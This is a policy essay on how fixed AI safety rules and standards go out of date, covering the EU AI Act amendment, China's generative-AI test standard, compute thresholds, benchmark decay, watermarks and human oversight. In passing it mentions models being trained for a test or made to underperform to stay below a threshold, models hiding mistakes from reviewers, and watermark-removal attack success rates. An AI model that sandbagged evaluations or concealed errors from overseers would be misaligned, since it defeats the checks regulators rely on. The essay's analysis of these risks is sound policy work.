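IEC 61508, an older standard for the safety of electronic systems, was written for conventional software. It recommends against using AI where safety depends on it, because nobody can verify the parts of an AI system as they would verify ordinary code. That advice was reasonable in 2010, when IEC published the software part, but it could also discourage an engineer from using an AI safeguard that works better than the conventional one. ISO and IEC have been preparing a separate document on AI in safety functions.

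As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points providers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the EU's AI Office drew up with companies and other groups. Providers can rely on the code to show that they meet their duties if the Commission has assessed it as adequate, but only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity.

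The 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to formally approve such a code through an implementing act. The Commission now only publishes its assessment. This should make the code easier to revise, because a new version no longer needs a legal act, but the code gives companies less legal certainty than a standard would.

### Whether a neutral law lasts longer

Technology neutrality is the principle that a law should regulate what a technology does without favoring a particular technique. The EU adopted it for telecommunications in 2002, and the Commission presents the AI Act as following it. *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* (Ojanen, 2025) analyzed nine policy documents to find out whether the principle made the Act more durable.

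The Commission's original 2021 proposal regulated AI according to its use, for instance in education or policing. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, did not fit this approach because people could use it for almost anything. Lawmakers proposed special rules for general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy objected that the Act should regulate applications of AI, not the technology itself, and several industry groups agreed with them. The rules went into the Act anyway, along with the compute threshold.

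Ojanen concludes that this departure from neutrality made the Act more future-proof, since it would otherwise have missed an important new kind of AI. This is convincing about the Act's coverage, but a rule can cover the right systems and still lock in the wrong technique or number. The compute threshold widened the Act's reach, and it is also one of the provisions most likely to need updating.

Neutral wording also has a drawback, because someone still has to choose the techniques. Under the AI Act, much of that work falls to CEN and CENELEC. Ojanen worries that industry dominates these bodies and that they will settle political questions about fairness and rights in technical language, outside public debate. The same objection applies to frequent amendments by the Commission. Letting experts revise a text quickly makes it easier to keep up to date but gives elected politicians less say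 in it.

### The numbers in the Chinese standard

GB/T 45654-2025 leaves much less to later documents. China's market regulator and its standards agency issued it in April 2025, and it took effect that November. Its drafters included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek, universities and government institutes.

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025, English translation), from China's State Administration for Market Regulation, lists 31 risks. Eight concern what the standard calls socialist core values, including inciting people to overthrow the state, harming the national image, and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine concern discrimination. The rest include violations of privacy, infringement of intellectual property, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information. Safety in this standard includes political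 control of content, so a technique that scores better on the tests does not necessarily protect users better.

At least 90 percent of a model's sampled output must be free of these risks. Developers must also avoid any training data source with more than 5 percent illegal or harmful content. An appendix describes how to do the assessment.

| What the developer prepares | Minimum size | Updated at least | Test and pass mark |
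|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 10,000 keywords | Weekly | No separate pass mark |
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | Monthly | At least 90 percent acceptable output, from 1,000 or more questions |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | Monthly | Refuses at least 95 percent of 300 or more |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | Monthly | Refuses no more than 5 percent of 300 or more |

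The 90 percent test takes place twice, once with people judging the output and once with software. The keyword list must have at least 200 entries for each of the eight political and public-order risks and 100 for each kind of discrimination. Those minimums account for 2,500 of the 10,000 keywords, and the developer can choose how to divide the rest.

The last two rows of the table are meant to be used together. A model that refuses everything would pass a refusal test, so the second set of questions checks that it will still discuss subjects a cautious model might avoid, including China's political system, ethnic groups and history, as well as gender and health.

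These numbers come from a Chinese standard that is recommended rather than mandatory, according to a catalog entry, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025). The appendix is marked "for Reference", but the main text refers readers to it for the method of measuring the 90 percent rate. The standard is also meant to support the filing and registration of AI services that can influence public opinion, so a developer that needs to register probably has good reason to follow the appendix closely.

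The standard restricts some changes more than others. A developer can replace the keywords and questions as often as it likes, because the standard fixes only their number and coverage. It can also add better filters, because the main text accepts "other means" besides keywords and classification models, which are AI systems that sort content into categories. If a new filter made keywords useless, a developer following the appendix would still have to maintain a list of 10,000, which would waste some effort but do little harm.

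The tests are harder to avoid. They score a model's output question by question, so they suit a chatbot better than an AI agent that carries out a long series of actions. The standard also suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then retest it, but it does not clearly require them to keep the assessment questions separate. A developer could end up training its model on the test questions, and an inspector could then learn little from a high score about how the model handles questions it has not seen.

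CSET, the Georgetown University research center that published the translation, doubts that officials can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

The standard developed from a technical document that the responsible committee published in February 2024. It became a national standard 14 months later and took effect 21 months after the document appeared. This is fast compared with Europe, but the main techniques stayed the same. The contents list in CSET's translation of an earlier version already includes a keyword library, a bank of test questions and a bank of questions to refuse. The committee added detail to the existing approach, as owners of essential patents often do when they upgrade a standard without replacing it.

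GB/T 45654-2025 requires developers to follow the relevant national regulations and standards when labeling AI-generated images and videos. It doesn't name an edition, so the requirement changes when the government changes its labeling rules. Its definitions come partly from another standard, also cited without a date, so they can change too. American agencies cannot use undated references like these in their regulations.

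### Who can change each text

How long it takes to replace a safeguard depends on which of these texts contains it. The times below come from the cases so far, except those for the compute threshold, which come from the Act.

| What the text fixes | Who can change it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight and the duty to mark output | European Parliament and Council | About 8 months for the 2026 amendment |
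| Compute threshold | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Up to 3 months after notification, or 6 if extended, plus preparation |
| Methods in harmonised standards | CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request | 41 months from the request to the first standard |
| Methods in the general-purpose AI code | AI Office and participants, with the Commission assessing the result | No fixed time |
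| Keyword lists, question banks and pass marks | China's market regulator and standards agency | 14 months from technical document to national standard |

American car rules usually change more slowly than the private standards they cite, but the EU amended its AI statute in less time than its standards bodies took to finish one standard. This comparison makes the statute look easier to change than it is, because much of the amendment only moved dates, while the standards bodies had to write new technical requirements.

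### What the 2026 amendment changed

The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025. Parliament approved it on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). A&O Shearman's briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives its entry into force as July 27. Most of the duties on high-risk systems would have started six days later. That start date forced a decision much as an expiry date would, since the duties would otherwise have taken effect without the standards.

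| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | Duties from August 2, 2026 | From December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Duties from August 2, 2027 | From August 2, 2028 |
| AI skills of staff | Organizations must ensure a sufficient level | They must take measures to support these skills |
| Plan for monitoring a system after sale | The Commission could impose a template | Guidance and a voluntary template by September 2, 2027 |
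| Sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban in the Act | Ban on AI systems that produce them, from December 2, 2026 |

Parliament and the Council attributed the new dates to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The amendment did not change the human oversight requirement, the compute threshold or the basic duty to mark AI output. It moved AI in machinery out of the Act's ordinary system and required the Commission to write matching requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

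The new ban shows how a rule can avoid naming a technique. It covers systems designed to make the prohibited images, and general image generators that can foreseeably produce them and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The preamble lists filters, refusal training and abuse detection as examples. It treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A filter that is adequate in 2026 may therefore be inadequate in 2028, even if the law does not change. But a provider cannot be sure in advance that its filter is good enough.

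Another provision could discourage improvements. High-risk systems that are on the market before the new dates do not have to meet the requirements unless their design changes significantly. The provider can keep selling new units of the same model. If it makes a major change to improve safety, the system may lose this exemption and have to meet every requirement at once. Makers of certified encryption modules had a similar reason to leave flaws unfixed. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes.

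### Flexibility and weakening

The amendment was flexible in that lawmakers responded to a practical problem within months. Enforcing the duties on time might have produced a lot of paperwork and inconsistent decisions, because providers had no agreed way to show compliance and some countries had no authority ready to check it. NHTSA similarly said that the technology was not ready when it postponed its automatic braking rule.

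It also weakened protection. People whose job or loan applications go through a high-risk system will wait 16 months longer for the Act's safeguards, and systems launched in the meantime may escape them for years. The duty on staff skills is now weaker. Lawmakers could have postponed only the requirements that depended most on missing standards, but this would not have solved the shortage of national authorities.

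*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticizes the amendment from the other side and argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. It calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they postpone these demands without removing them. This supports the view that the amendment weakens the Act mostly by delaying the high-risk requirements, which remain largely intact.

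The amendment shows that the EU can quickly move dates, narrow duties and add a ban. It doesn't show how quickly the EU can replace an established AI safeguard with a better one, because none of the changes did that. Most of the high-risk duties have never applied, so there has been little chance to discover which of their safeguards work badly.

If the remaining standards progress at the average European speed, those written in Europe will be ready about three months before the new December 2027 date, but those based on international work will miss both new dates. The amendment also requires the Commission to request further standards that combine the AI Act with other product laws, and this work may take experts away from the remaining standards. If the standards are late again, the Commission can write its own common specifications. If it doesn't, Parliament and the Council will have to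 choose between enforcing the duties without standards and postponing them a second time.

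## Which AI safeguards can safely be fixed in a rule

A duty to report serious AI incidents could stay useful for decades, while a test that catches dangerous models in 2026 may catch none in 2028. Suppose a safeguard goes out of date T years after a regulator adopts it, and replacing it then takes R years. If this cycle repeats, the rule is out of date for a fraction R/(T + R) of the time, which is larger when safeguards go out of date sooner.

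| Case | T (years) | R (years) | Share of time outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow technology, slow revision | 10 | 9 | 47 percent |
| Fast technology, slow revision | 1.5 | 4 | 73 percent |
| Fast technology, fast revision | 1.5 | 0.5 | 25 percent |

The United States took about nine years to answer Toyota's petition on adaptive headlamps. The European Commission's target for harmonised standards is four years, and Parliament and the Council can spend at most six months considering a new compute threshold. The AI values are illustrative because there is little data on how long AI safeguards last.

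The result depends only on the ratio of R to T. If a safeguard lasts 1.5 years instead of 10, the regulator has to replace it in about 16 months instead of nine years to match the 47 percent in the first row.

The model assumes that the safeguard is up to date when the rule appears, but it can become obsolete during drafting. Suppose a committee chooses a watermark in January 2027 and publishes its standard in January 2029. If someone finds a reliable way to remove the watermark in July 2028, the standard is six months out of date on publication. If every edition follows the same timeline, the standard is never up to date. Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, an Oxford paper based on interviews with 50 standards experts, reports that ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. Even on the shortest of these timelines, a technique that lasts 18 months after it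 is chosen would be out of date by publication.

The share of time a rule is outdated also doesn't measure harm, which depends on whether firms may add the better safeguard. Suppose that safeguard would prevent 100 incidents a year. A rule that prohibits it and is outdated 25 percent of the time allows an average of 25 preventable incidents a year. A rule that only sets a minimum could be outdated 73 percent of the time and allow about 7, if firms responsible for 90 percent of the incidents adopt the better safeguard anyway.

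### How fast AI is changing

The best-known measure of the pace of AI is the time horizon, used by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated in November that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. At that pace, they would double five times in eighteen months, a 32-fold increase.

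The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but that individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doublings also don't all represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) calculated that a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

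Time horizons on ordinary work may also be much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

Even with a perfect measure of capability, we could not predict how long a safeguard will last. The AES encryption standard has survived 25 years of faster computers, while SIKE, another encryption scheme, was broken by an attack that needed very little computing power. A safeguard weakens as AI improves if it depends on the model being bad at something, such as hiding its mistakes from a reviewer, but a duty to keep records hardly depends on capability.

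### Fixed benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for comparing models, and SWE-bench Verified shows how quickly one can stop being useful. It contains 500 bugs from open-source projects. The model reads a description of each bug and writes a fix, which has to pass tests the model cannot see. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three engineers reviewing each one.

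Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advised developers to stop reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that one of its models could not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Many of the tests required a detail that the problem description never mentioned, so they rejected working fixes.

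That is about 82 flawed problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem and failed every flawed one would score about 84 percent, and the best score had already reached 80.9 percent.

OpenAI also found that models from three companies, including its own, could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of some problems. The models had evidently seen these during training, so a higher score could reflect memory as well as skill. The research group Epoch AI now marks the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

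Suppose a law had required stricter security for any model that scored 85 percent on a particular test. It might have covered a weaker model that had memorized the answers but missed a highly capable one that had never seen them. The law would have needed a new test within 18 months, partly because the original expert review had missed flaws in the first one.

METR's own tests aged about as fast. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In March 2026, a year after METR introduced the measure, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that one model's horizon was about 12 hours. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so if a rule had set a limit of 24 hours, no one could have told whether the model exceeded it. METR has since added longer tasks.

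These two cases suggest that a fixed test of the most advanced models lasts 12 to 18 months. A rule can require a test to have certain properties rather than name a specific one, for example that an outside laboratory writes the questions, keeps them secret and replaces them regularly. The Chinese standard partly does this, with monthly updates to its question banks.

### Compute thresholds

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In January 2025, five months after the AI Act entered into force, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter (an adjustable number the model uses) for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. The model underlying R1 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion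 tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold.

R1 nevertheless did better on standard mathematics and programming tests than the original GPT-4, whose training used about twice the threshold, according to outside estimates. This is partly because R1 spends more computation on each answer, which the threshold does not count. Leicht argues in *A Moving Target* that this shift, known as inference scaling, left the AI Act's threshold suited to an earlier kind of model. SB 1047, a California bill with a compute threshold that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have had the same problem.

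Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that computation and model size are easy to measure but often poor proxies for harm, because the same model can write children's stories or screen job applicants. They recommend using technical proxies sparingly and regulating particular uses instead.

That argument does not show how often a compute threshold picks the wrong models. R1 is one clear miss, although matching a covered model's capabilities does not prove that it is as dangerous. Some misses are acceptable if the threshold only determines which models are examined more closely. The Commission can also designate models below it. Misses would matter much more if the threshold alone determined which models needed safeguards.

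### Watermarks and labels

A mark on AI output can fail because someone removes it on purpose. In a 2025 paper, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo tested an attack that doesn't require knowing which watermark an image carries. After the attack, the most durable watermark they tested was detectable in only 43 percent of images. Fahad Shamshad and colleagues reported in another 2025 paper that their winning entry in a watermark-removal contest had a success rate of 95.7 percent.

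Marks also fail when nobody attacks them. In October 2025, the *Washington Post* attached a standard digital record of origin to an AI-generated video and uploaded it to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real. The record was sound, but the platforms removed or ignored it.

How long a watermarking technique stays useful therefore depends on its purpose. Current techniques may already be outdated when a rule adopts them if they have to stop a determined forger, but they could last for years as a way to identify ordinary AI images from people who are not hiding anything, provided that platforms check for the watermarks. Neither removal paper measured performance in ordinary use, so they provide little evidence about this second purpose.

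### Human overseers

The AI Act requires human oversight for AI that helps choose job applicants. In a 2025 experiment, Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington tested how well people correct such a system. The 528 participants chose candidates for 16 jobs. When a simulated AI gave no recommendations, or neutral ones, they chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When its recommendations were severely biased, participants followed them about 90 percent of the time.

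The participants were online volunteers, and professional recruiters with more time might do better. But a person oversaw every decision in the experiment, so having a human overseer is, on its own, weak evidence of protection.

Human overseers can also become less skilled as they work with AI. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined doctors at four Polish centers who had begun using AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found growths 28.4 percent of the time before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterward. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

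A rule could require overseers to catch a minimum share of known errors mixed into ordinary cases. Airport security staff already take a similar test, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. A score below the minimum could reveal a careless overseer or an AI whose mistakes have become too subtle for people to notice. The same test could also show when another technique catches more errors.

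### What to standardise

Roberts and Ziosi think that ISO and similar bodies should write standards only for well-established ("trailing-edge") matters, such as procedures for managing risk. Faster organizations, including government AI safety institutes and industry consortia, would write detailed specifications for newer problems, such as how to test the latest models.

The best argument for this division is that a committee that works by consensus cannot write a good test before experts agree on one. In a case study on fairness in language models, experts disagreed about what a fair result is. The American four-fifths rule treats selecting a protected group at less than 80 percent of the rate of the most favored group as possible evidence of discrimination. One interviewee pointed out that a system built to that rule would be illegal to use in Britain. Interviewees also warned that a certificate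 for a constantly changing model might lose its value soon after an assessor issues it.

The main weakness is that the newest and possibly most serious risks are left to organizations that cannot enforce their specifications. Many of these organizations also work closely with AI companies. Roberts and Ziosi acknowledge that companies have little reason to develop strong standards against harm to other people unless someone pressures them.

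Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, would rely on voluntary private standards because they expect them to adapt faster than government regulation. They accept that such standards are not binding and that industry can capture them. They also note that a more detailed standard gives clearer guidance but goes out of date sooner.

Another group of proposals would require each developer to write a safety plan and submit to an outside audit. Leicht supports reporting requirements, whistleblower protections and third-party testing because they work whichever safety technique comes next. Leicht is more skeptical of rules that take effect only when a model reaches a certain test score. Developers could train a model for the test or make it underperform to stay below that score.

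An audit is limited by the evidence the auditor can see and explain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential information about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this was to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgment on evidence that METR said often had several plausible interpretations.

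Safety plans can also turn into paperwork. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. It finds that companies increasingly use guidelines and toolkits, but these often do not fit the product or the daily work. It recommends rules that companies can put into practice and that hold them accountable for substance as well as procedure.

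One argument for naming minimum techniques in a rule is that it makes the rule easier to enforce. An inspector will struggle to prove that oversight was not "effective", but can easily check whether a company encrypts its model files or runs a required test. A small firm also knows what it has to do. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) calls for prescriptive standards for AI agents, checked by accredited auditors. The proposal is modelled on Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity.

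An insurer can change the safeguards it requires when a policy is renewed, often after a year, so a prescriptive rule set this way could be revised fairly quickly. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which would benefit from such a system.

Techniques named in a rule can become outdated before anyone revises the rule. Requiring the same technique in many systems also gives them the same point of failure. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments. If all three used the same required filter, one successful attack could affect most of the market.

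These positions conflict less if a rule places each requirement where people can revise it at the right speed. The placements below are judgments based on the evidence above.

| Requirement | How fast it probably ages | Where to put it |
|---|---|---|
| Report incidents, keep records, admit auditors | Slowly | Statute |
| Oversee high-risk decisions | The duty slowly, the method faster | Duty in the statute, catch rates in a regulation |
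| Compute threshold | Within a few years | Regulation with a fixed review date |
| Particular benchmark | In 12 to 18 months | List that an agency can change within months |
| Particular watermark | At once against forgers, unknown in ordinary use | The same kind of list |

### Where the comparison with cars and medical devices holds

Car and device rules are a good guide to why organizations keep an old safeguard, because the reasons don't depend on how fast the technology changes. Firms wait for one another to switch, laboratories own equipment for the old test, and a company that departs from an official text takes a legal risk.

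Car safety rules are a limited guide to how long AI products take to change. When the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, allowed gentler airbags, millions of cars with the old ones stayed on the road. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can replace a filter for every user in a day, so most of the delay in replacing a required filter comes from gathering evidence and changing the text of the rule. The exception is a model anyone can download, because its developer cannot update copies other people already have.

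AI safeguards also face people who are trying to defeat them. A roof that passed NHTSA's test in 2016 protects people just as well ten years later, because the forces in a rollover don't change in response to stronger roofs. Encryption is a closer comparison, since attackers publish better attacks and a technique can fail suddenly. Among the car cases, only Volkswagen's emissions software comes close, and there the manufacturer itself was defeating the test.

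The largest difference is the shortage of agreed measures for general-purpose models. Wang and colleagues explain that developers can test a system built for one task on that task, within known limits, and that other evaluators can repeat the result. For example, they can compare a loan model's predictions with whether borrowers repaid. A general-purpose model has no single task, and its benchmark score may be a poor guide to how it performs in a hospital or a school. The lessons from device rules therefore apply better to software that reads medical scans than to a chatbot.

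Passing a test also guarantees less for an AI model than for a brake, because a model can behave differently when it gets a request that nobody tried during certification (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, *Position*, 2026). AI may not solve the shortage of good tests soon, either. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

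Car regulators could also count deaths, which is how NHTSA learned that airbags were killing children. No comparable record exists for AI. Trout and colleagues propose a shared incident database for insurers and mandatory disclosure of severe incidents. Without such data, a regulator may not notice that a safeguard has stopped working, and T in the model will remain a guess.

### One clause written two ways

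The AI Act's duty to mark AI output shows how particular techniques can become standard even under a flexible law. The European Commission announced a code of practice on June 10, less than eight weeks before the duty took effect (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Independent experts wrote the code (Munch, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). Although the code is voluntary, a company that uses a different technique may then have more to explain.

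Suppose a legislature wants its own clause on marking AI-generated images. Wasi and colleagues suggest that laws should define what is acceptable, while technical standards with numbered versions specify how to demonstrate it. The revisable version below follows this suggestion. The watermark "Mark-1" and all the numbers are invented.

| Part of the clause | Rigid version | Revisable version |
|---|---|---|
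| Duty | Put the Mark-1 watermark, version 1.0, in every AI-generated image | Mark every AI-generated image so that anyone can identify it with a free tool |
| Test | The tool detects 95 percent of a published set of marked images | An independent laboratory uses new, secret images. The tool detects 95 percent of marked ones after ordinary handling, such as cropping, and wrongly flags at most 1 in 10,000 human-made ones |
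| Accepted techniques | Mark-1 only | Any technique on an agency's list, which is open to every technique that passes the test |
| Review | None | The laboratory repeats the test every six months, and the agency must act within three months of a failure |
| Retirement | When the legislature amends the law | Three months after the agency's decision, though tools must still recognize old marks |

Suppose Mark-1 stops working after 18 months because a popular app starts processing images in a way that destroys it. If the legislature needs four years to amend the rigid clause, the clause is outdated 73 percent of the time. Under the revisable clause, replacement takes six months if the laboratory tests Mark-1 just after the app changes and a year if the last test was just before, so the clause is outdated between 25 and 40 percent of the time. More frequent tests would bring the figure closer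 to 25 percent.

The limit on false alarms prevents a company from passing with a tool that flags everything. Even with a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, a platform that checks 10 million human-made images a day could wrongly label 1,000 of them.

The 95 percent requirement covers only ordinary handling. If it also covered deliberate removal, every watermark that Kassis and Hengartner tested would fail, and companies would have no lawful way to comply. The laboratory should still test watermarks against deliberate removal and publish the results, because people need to know that an image without a watermark may still be AI-generated.

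The revisable clause also has drawbacks. A company might have to change its watermark twice in three years, and a platform would have to run a detection tool for every technique on the list. The agency could reduce the burden on platforms by requiring all listed techniques to work with one shared tool, but that tool could then become hard to replace.

A list that an agency can change quickly is also easier to weaken. The legislature could reduce this risk by writing the 95 percent and 1 in 10,000 limits into the law and letting the agency change only the techniques. The agency could then add a better watermark within months, while a company that wanted a lower detection rate would have to persuade the legislature.
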